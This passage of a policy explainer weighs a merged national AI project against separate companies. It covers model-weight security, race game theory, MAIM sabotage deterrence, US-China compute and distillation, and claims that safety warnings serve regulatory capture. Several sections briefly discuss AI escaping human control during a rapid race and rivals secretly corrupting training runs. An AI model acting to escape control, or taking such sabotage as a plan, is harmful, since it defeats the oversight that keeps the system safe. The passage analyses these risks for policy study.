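Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want developers to build AI that refuses to help with a coup. Soldiers and officials can block a coup by refusing to take part, and if AI replaces them, it could do the same. Outsiders would have to verify that the AI would really refuse and that nobody could secretly retrain it. Military commanders may dislike any AI that can refuse an order, but this rule would be much narrower than Anthropic's two exceptions, since a coup is not a lawful purpose. The hardest cases would be disputes over the law itself, such as a contested election in which both sides claimed to be the legitimate government.

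## Would one project be more secure, and how would rivals respond?

Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of foreign theft almost justifies a single project by itself. If Chinese spies can copy a finished model, an American lead is worth very little. But a project that protected its secrets well and openly aimed to win would give other governments stronger reasons to steal from it, copy it or attack it.

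### What developers have to protect

The most obvious target is a model's weights, which a thief can copy like any other file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, sets out a widely used scale of five security levels for protecting them. According to *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, a developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, one at level 3 can stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and one at level 5 can withstand a state that has made it a priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) assumes that attackers at the top level may have expertise years ahead of anything public. Frontier companies are not on track to keep out a state and would probably need help, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026).

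Developers also have to protect algorithmic insights, the methods that make their models better. A guarded data centre can protect weights, but insights are harder to guard because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal them and notes that some insights could leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

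### One large target or several smaller ones

Forethought points out that some weaknesses increase with the number of projects and others with the total number of people and buildings. Merging five companies would leave one security system that could fail instead of five, but it would not necessarily reduce the number of employees a foreign agency could bribe or threaten. A very large project might have more staff and sites than the companies it replaced.

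Suppose each of five companies has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its best model to thieves. The chance that at least one loses it is 41 per cent. Merging the companies into a single project would reduce the overall chance of a theft as long as the project's own risk stayed below 41 per cent, about four times the risk at any one company. But thieves would get more from the project, because it would hold the combined work of all five. The merger would also have less of an advantage if one technique worked against all the companies.

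The risk from staff, by contrast, depends on how many people have access to the secrets. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak among 5,000 people is 39 per cent, whether they work for one employer or five. With 500 people, it falls to 5 per cent. Aschenbrenner's plan to move a few hundred researchers to a secure site would therefore help, but separate companies could also restrict access.

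A single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it could spend more on security than any one company and use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign agencies might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. Forethought therefore expects a merger to do more to keep models away from criminals than from China, which has far more resources and would have a stronger motive to steal them.

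### Could the government protect several companies?

Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government could not secure several projects, though its researchers say they are not security experts. The government could protect them itself, or set a high security standard and make companies pay to meet it. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the highest security level.

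Some of that work, such as designing safer hardware or finding flaws in common software, would benefit every company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers from a few large owners, so securing those owners' data centres would protect more than one developer. But vetting staff and guarding offices would cost more with each site. The security argument for a merger is therefore strongest if the country only has enough specialists, or enough time, to protect one project properly.

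The Manhattan Project shows that a single project can fail to keep its secrets even under government control. The army ran it in secret, but Soviet agents still obtained its research. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, worked at the Los Alamos laboratory as part of the British team and passed on details of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. Fuchs needed access to do his job, so guards and fences could not stop him. The case does not show that several projects would have kept their secrets better.

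### The Manhattan Trap

If security did succeed, it could create a different danger. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that when a government races to superintelligence, its rivals will keep up if they can steal its research and may use force if they cannot.

Katzke and Futerman begin by accepting two assumptions that people use to justify a race. The first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and governments are rational, know this and put their own survival first. Under these assumptions, they argue, racing is extremely dangerous for three reasons:

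- **War.** China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished, and hope to keep the war limited. Putting everything in one secure place would make such an attack easier.
- **Loss of control.** To overpower every other army and AI system, superintelligence would have to improve extremely fast. Researchers would then have very little time to learn how to control it.
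- **Domestic power.** An AI that could defeat foreign armies would give the few people who controlled it the same advantage over their fellow citizens.

A country could avoid the risk of war if its rivals did not understand superintelligence, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to hide the project, but rivals would notice the electricity, chips and missing researchers. Its rivals might also not attack because they expected to win the race, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

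This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to be decisive, but it is less convincing about governments that are unsure. A government that thinks superintelligence might be decisive could well fund a project as insurance without being willing to bomb a nuclear power. A race could then go on for years without an attack, although the other two dangers would remain.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

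The threat of attack could also discourage a race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to dominate the world through AI endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of its AI. Its rivals therefore threaten to sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run at first, and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. Since every state knows this, none dares to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI superpowers are already in this position.

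*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states keep Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) stable by making clear in advance which actions would provoke which response, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what is happening inside them. The project that the US-China Commission proposed would be an obvious target for sabotage under MAIM, but a joint project that rivals could inspect might be less provocative than several secretive companies.

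Deterrence depends on knowing when to act. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that inspectors cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, and that the available measurements are often wrong. A rival could attack a harmless project by mistake or wait until a dangerous one had succeeded. Governments have also held back from such attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never did. MAIM may therefore do more to make governments nervous than to reliably stop a project.

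### Would rational governments race?

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose steady or accelerated development. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance falls to *x*. If either or both accelerate, each country's payoff falls by *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

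A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which each prefers steady development as long as it trusts the other to choose it too.

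For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 16. The table compares two versions of this example with the payoffs in two other papers. Each row uses its own scale.

| Payoff to one country | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's model, with *c* = 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| RAND's model, with *c* = 30 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 30 |
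| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The case for racing, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The first and last rows are prisoner's dilemmas. In the other two, a government's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also show restraint is above 11 per cent. In the RAND example with *c* at 30, that chance must be above 53 per cent. Both sets of numbers are only illustrations, but they show that fear of catastrophe may not be enough to stop a race if trust is low.

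Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, in which AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability *p*. If countries stick to one speed, steady development is stable when

(1 − *p*)/*p* × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

where *C* is what a country earns in a round if both develop steadily, and *F* is what it earns by accelerating alone. With *c* at 10, the part in square brackets is 6. If *p* is 0.9, steady development has to pay only 0.67 more per round than accelerating. If *p* is 0.5, it has to pay 6 more. Where the prize outweighs the risk, cooperation therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer, which is a reason to negotiate early.

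The model assumes that one accelerating country creates the whole risk, so restraint doesn't reduce the risk for a country whose rival is already racing. If two racing countries were more dangerous than one, restraint would still help. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments agree about the risks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic about catastrophe as a deterrent, partly because it starts with the race already under way, whereas the RAND model starts before either country has chosen whether to race.

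In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the claim that governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. The case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who owns it, and that a rival is racing or will race. They argue that racing is a bad choice even for the likely winner, because it makes AI takeover, misuse and preventive war more likely. They also doubt that winning would bring complete domination.

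They concede that racing might make sense against a rival that was certain to race. But a government's actions affect what its rival does. Rendall and colleagues, who include both of them, found in October 2026 that China did not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence. If that finding is right, an American project with the declared aim of beating China could prompt China to start racing.

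### Would a bigger lead buy time?

Supporters of a single project can reply that it would let the United States slow down later. A country that is two years ahead can spend a year on safety and still finish first. A merger might increase the US lead by pooling compute, and so reduce the pressure to race at the most dangerous stage.

American developers already have far more compute than Chinese ones. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. The national gap is smaller, at about seven to one. About 72 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10 per cent in China. Parrack puts the ratio at nine to one.

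China will find it hard to close this gap with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Smuggling has helped more. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. That is about eight times the capacity of Horinger, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

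These figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total, only slightly more than OpenAI alone could use. That compute is split among several developers, so each has far less than OpenAI. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast.

Merging the five largest American developers would give the new project about 3.5 times OpenAI's compute. If research speed responded in the same way, it would nearly double. But China could merge its developers too. On Parrack's ratio, pooling all its compute would give its project about four times as much as one Chinese developer has, and its research would also roughly double in speed. A lead worth four months of Chinese research at the old speed would then last two months. The United States would have gained no extra time, and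 both countries would reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

This is a rough calculation, and China would have to take chips from businesses and the army to pool all its chips. But it supports Forethought's warning that a merger could leave the lead unchanged or reduce it. China might also respond by blockading Taiwan, though this would hurt China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. Even if the lead grew, a project meant to beat China would be politically hard to stop.

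Parrack thinks the United States could slow down without falling behind China, even if its AI companies don't merge. Its compute advantage should last for years, so it could match China's research with part of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and running AI across the economy. Slowing down would also give companies time to improve their defences against spies. This argument depends on export controls continuing to work, and on China not pooling its compute while American companies stay divided.

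### How much of China's progress comes from American models?

The best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the American frontier in early December, a small gap given the large difference in compute. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that policymakers should ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers could catch up within months if they mostly rely on their own research, but would slow down too if they mostly rely on American technology. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect at least some slowdown in China, arguing in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal.

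Much of the dispute concerns distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to industry. In one case, Shanghai researchers used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help create 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

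A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The documents show that the practice is common, but not how much it contributes to the best Chinese models. Distillation cannot copy all of a model's abilities and still requires compute. American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

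A single American project could make distillation harder by withholding its best models, but then the American public could not use them either. If it shared them widely, as Forethought's design requires, Chinese developers could still distill them. Separate companies face the same choice, so merging them would not solve the problem.

### How China might see an American project

Chinese state media already treat American proposals to slow down as attempts to hold China back. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who think both sides of the American debate want to contain China. This coverage may not reflect what China's leaders plan. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States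 should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

Forethought expects China to respond to a merger by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal American models. This is a major reason it doubts that centralising would make the United States much more likely to reach AGI first. It accepts it could be wrong if China lacks the compute to compete. Epoch AI's figures make such a shortage more plausible, but a shortage would also give China a stronger reason to steal models, because stealing one takes far less compute than training one.

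## Do safety warnings serve the companies that make them?

Chinese state media suspect that American calls for a slowdown are meant to hold China back, while many American critics suspect they are meant to hold back small companies. These critics think large developers stress the danger of AI to frighten governments into passing regulations that large developers can afford to comply with but that would ruin their smaller competitors.

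The full accusation against AI developers has three parts: that they exaggerate the danger, that they do it to get regulation, and that the regulation would hurt their competitors more than it hurts them. Each could be true without the others. For example, a company might sincerely fear its own technology and still ask for rules that suit it.

### From Ng to Sacks

The accusation that these warnings are self-serving became common in 2023, after Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the statement on extinction risk. That October Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs a fund for AI start-ups, told the Australian Financial Review that big technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. The same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting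 regulatory capture. Meta was giving away the weights of its models at the time, so limits on open models would have hurt it.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the same accusation in October 2025. Replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

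The dispute resumed in August 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast Sacks co-hosts that Amodei had predicted Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called the claim nonsense. Sacks then compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the American office that issues driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, but "we believe it is too powerful to centralize".

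Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei's second essay on pacing in November. According to VandeHei and Allen, this time he added that the rules could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build.

Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only rich companies could pay for independent tests, that a ten-person start-up could not staff a complicated compliance programme, and that limits on open models would push their users towards companies like Anthropic. He compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could get through it. Some on the left share his suspicion of the companies but draw a different conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants the government to regulate AI but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

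### Bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture means that regulation serves the companies it covers instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in 1971. He argued that industries often seek regulation because a few companies can each gain a lot from a favourable rule, while each customer loses too little to fight it.

Companies can benefit from strict rules that keep newcomers out, or from weak rules and lenient inspectors. Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting strict rules. A company that wants to exclude newcomers would lobby to make a bill tougher, whereas one that wants to be left alone would lobby to weaken it.

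The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 why sincere campaigners and self-interested businesses often support the same rule. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers could profit without arguing for it in public.

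In a 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who want protection from start-ups and open-source competitors as the bootleggers. A company like Anthropic is harder to classify because it might fit both descriptions.

Yandle's theory gives no reason to think the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. It does suggest reading the details of a rule closely, because a bootlegger who wanted shops to close on Sundays would not have wanted more police looking for illegal whisky. If large developers are using warnings to exclude competitors, several things should follow:

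- They lobby for demanding bills and against lenient ones.
- The rules they support cover small companies.
- Compliance costs them little and their competitors a lot.
- They warn more loudly when they have something to gain.
- Their election money goes to candidates who want strict rules.

### Which bills the companies supported

OpenAI's record mostly contradicts the first prediction. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks, which the governor later vetoed. A year later OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of the state's own.

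Anthropic has been friendlier to regulation, but it has also tried to soften it. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that the company publicly opposed SB 1047 and later endorsed SB 53, a far weaker law. This leaves out how Anthropic's position on SB 1047 changed. In July 2024 the company asked for amendments, including less power for the state to act before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers made many of the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic helped weaken the bill, then gave it mild support while its largest competitors fought it.

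For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others, which is close to the opposite of Sacks's fear. Fifteen of them described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academics. The interviews show what these experts suspected, but not how often it happened.

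Better evidence appeared in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

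*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let the evaluators certify themselves. One lawyer expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would have to consider how blocking it might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI.

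Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research, but he thinks Anthropic's business interests won. Mowshowitz offers a slightly different explanation, that the company now fears a hostile government more than a lack of enforcement. This is plausible, since the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic that year.

The draft is bad evidence for Sacks's theory, because cheap audits by self-certified evaluators would be cheap for small companies too and so would make a poor barrier to entry. It is much better evidence for the kind of capture that Wei and colleagues' experts feared. The leak put Anthropic on the defensive, as Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, and its head of federal affairs promised to revise the section on state laws. Six weeks later, in his November essay, Amodei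 supported letting states pass stricter laws. Either the criticism changed the company's position, or the company asks for more in its public essays than in its lobbying.

### Exemptions and compliance costs

Amodei says that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Kahn reports that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or spending on training is below a certain level. The main duties in SB 53, for example, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they would not apply to Miller's ten-person start-up.

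Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. Suppose complying with a law costs any company $20 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, so it would pay 0.03 per cent of its revenue. A company with revenue of $500 million would pay 4 per cent, 130 times the share. An exemption protects companies below the threshold, but a company just above it would be at a disadvantage.

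Compliance costs may not reduce competition at the frontier by much. A single one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, about 1,900 times the assumed compliance cost, so anyone who can raise the money to challenge Anthropic can pay for auditors. Kahn makes a similar argument about restaurants, noting that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 even though they have to obey many safety rules that chains find easier to follow.

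Most of the custom models that Sacks worries about would fall below any threshold for frontier training. The difficult case is a business that makes small changes to an open model whose original training was above the threshold. A badly written law could make that business responsible for testing the whole model. Lawmakers could avoid this by stating how much someone has to change a model before they count as its developer.

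The accusation is most convincing for open models. No developer can recall published weights, so a rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw their models would effectively ban open ones and remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Amodei says he wants rules that address the particular risks of open-weight models while leaving room for them, but whether those models would survive depends on provisions that nobody has written yet.

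Anthropic has a financial reason to want less competition. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company cannot afford to lose its place in what is effectively an oligopoly. The same would be true of any company with such large computing bills, including those that lobby against regulation.

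### Warnings before a share sale

*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), a September Associated Press report carried by ABC News, suggested that warning that their own products are dangerous could help AI companies gain political influence before the midterm elections and raise money by selling shares to the public. Experts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

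A company that warns that AI could overpower humanity is also telling investors that its product is extremely powerful. The timing of Anthropic's share sale gives some support to the suspicion that such warnings serve the company. Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, and Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November. The sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

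But Anthropic's leaders were giving similar warnings long before then. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records that Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI could help people make biological weapons within two or three years, and that four of the company's founders signed that year's statement on extinction risk from AI. Eleven days after the share sale, Amodei published his second essay and announced a delay to the next model. If Anthropic had given warnings only to sell shares, it could have stopped after the sale, although it still has a share price to protect.

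There is little evidence that the September warnings raised Anthropic's valuation. In May investors valued the company at $965 billion, about 20.5 times its annualised revenue of $47 billion. The November valuation was about 23 times annualised August revenue, but the multiple of November revenue was probably lower because revenue had been growing quickly. Sales growth can therefore account for most of the increase in valuation, though this is only a rough check because many other things affect share prices.

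The timing may also have a legal reason. A company that sells shares has to tell investors about serious risks. In its registration document, which became public in late October, Anthropic says that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Lansing argues that Amodei could hardly have denied such dangers in September while the company was preparing to disclose them.

In the same document, Anthropic tells investors that the regulation it supports could raise its costs and "slow our growth relative to competitors". It also warns of "political backlash" against its views on safety, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. These admissions are only weak evidence against the idea that Anthropic supports regulation to get ahead, because companies list almost every imaginable risk in these documents, partly to protect themselves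 from lawsuits.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, suspects a different benefit. She told the Associated Press that the companies are more comfortable talking about unproven future threats than about data centres, surveillance or the military systems that already help to kill people. If the companies meant to distract the public, they did not stop voters from going against AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

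### Election money

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Their donors show that the industry is divided on regulation.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation, and one federal law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Dario Amodei; Anthropic, through a linked non-profit |
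| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Andreessen and Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave $25 million each. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to the non-profit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because paying for a group's other work can free the rest of its money for campaigns.

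The fight centred on Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI and ran for Congress. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42 per cent of it on his race. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future spent $8 million without getting rid of the policy it opposed.

Over the whole campaign, committees that favoured regulation outspent their opponents. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $44.4 million from safety and populist groups and $27.9 million from what she calls the Tech Right. Another tracker, cited by Stan, puts total spending at $79 million. Anthropic's support for Public First fits the prediction that a company seeking regulatory capture would back candidates who want strict rules, but it fits a sincere belief in regulation just as well.

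OpenAI doesn't fit well with the prediction that large developers will support safety rules to protect themselves from start-ups. Its president, Greg Brockman, is among the biggest donors to Leading the Future, which campaigns against such rules. He would have little reason to fund that campaign if the rules protected every large developer. His donations also conflict with his public statements, since in November he and Sam Altman called for limits on superintelligence.

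Opponents of regulation have commercial interests too. Andreessen accused AI executives of acting like bootleggers, but his firm invests in AI start-ups that would rather not pay for compliance. Sacks is also a venture capitalist. When the Future of Life Institute criticised companies' safety practices in July 2026, Mistral objected that a few companies should not decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral's business depends on open models. Dismissing arguments because of financial interest would exclude nearly all the main participants on both sides.

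### What a motive can prove

Fear of superhuman machines is older than the companies. The mathematician Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Both men may have become more willing to repeat such views because doing so was profitable, but they did not invent them to protect a business.

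Journalists who have questioned these executives mostly think they are sincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Some employees have also made sacrifices for their beliefs. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he thought the two companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Coxon wanted the industry to stop work on superhuman systems, which would not increase an employer's market share.

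A warning can be true even if the company giving it is dishonest, but a motive to give false warnings should make it less persuasive. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is extremely dangerous, and believes a company would say so 90 per cent of the time if it were. If the company would give a false warning only 10 per cent of the time, hearing one should raise the estimate to 69 per cent. If warnings are profitable and the company would give a false one 60 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise only to 27 per cent. The estimate should not fall below 20 per cent in either case, because the company is still more likely to give a warning if the danger is real.

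People who distrust the companies should look for evidence that does not depend on the companies' word, such as outside tests, documented incidents and the views of scientists with no financial stake in them. Actions that set a company back are also better evidence than essays. OpenAI's two-week pause in parts of its training after the Hugging Face attack is hard to explain as marketing alone, although it also protected the company from another embarrassing incident.

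### The opposite accusation

Other critics think safety talk helps companies race. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's staff are genuinely worried. He thinks their concern makes the company more harmful, because if people who understand the danger are building AI, everyone else can feel entitled to build it too.

The Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's share sale. The statement says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

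Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the organisers' three specific charges:

- Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a central advantage.
- In February it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the set of safety commitments it had made to the public, by dropping its promises to pause even if competitors did not.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

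The policy change is the most damaging of these, because the promise to pause regardless of competitors was the clearest way Anthropic's safety talk could have made it lose the race. The leaked draft and the amendments to SB 1047 support the charge about lobbying. Self-improvement could be both a danger and an advantage, so presenting it as both is not necessarily dishonest, but it does give the company a reason to continue.

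The signatories want very different things. They include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, run or helped to found companies with their own interests in AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the coalition "rare". Its breadth shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but the signatories could not agree on what should replace Anthropic's approach.

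Both this accusation and Sacks's hold that safety talk is useful to Anthropic, but they differ on how the company will behave. Sacks expects it to seek rules tough enough to exclude competitors. The statement also includes a complaint about "self-serving regulation", but its organisers expect Anthropic to enjoy a good reputation while keeping the rules that bind it weak. The October draft fits the organisers' view much better. The accusations also lead to opposite remedies. Sacks wants no new regulator, while someone who thinks voluntary promises are a cover for racing has a strong reason to make them compulsory.

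*AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a dispute among safety advocates. Some want to persuade developers to stop advancing AI, while others want the most responsible developers to stay in the lead. Anthropic belongs to the second camp. It argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, so safety-minded companies should be at the frontier, and it calls this strategy "a calculated bet".

Whether the bet is good depends on what competitors would do without Anthropic. In Gan's model, one company that slowed down alone would cut the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. To justify racing, Anthropic would have to reduce the danger by more than that through its research, its example to other companies and its influence on the law. The model leaves out an effect that worries Shapira. If Anthropic's presence convinces talented researchers and governments that someone can race responsibly,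 the other companies may speed up too.

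## How comparisons with weapons and arms races shape policy

Even people who sincerely warn about AI often describe the danger by comparing AI with something familiar. The comparison affects whom they want to put in charge. Someone who thinks of AI as a weapon will probably want the armed forces in charge, while someone who thinks of it as a new medicine will want a regulator.

### How a danger becomes a security threat

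Scholars of international relations call one form of this process securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In outline, it works like this:

1. Someone with authority, such as a minister, a general or a respected scientist, declares that something threatens the survival of a country or another group that people value.
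2. The speaker argues that ordinary politics cannot deal with the threat and asks for an exceptional measure, such as secrecy, emergency powers or a ban.
3. An audience whose support the speaker needs, such as a parliament or the public, accepts or rejects the argument.
4. If the audience accepts it, the government can do things that people would normally resist.

Securitisation theory applies whether or not the threat is real. A speech is only an attempt at securitisation, which fails if the audience is not convinced. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2017 Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was just a sales pitch.

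Several attempts to securitise AI have been under way at once:

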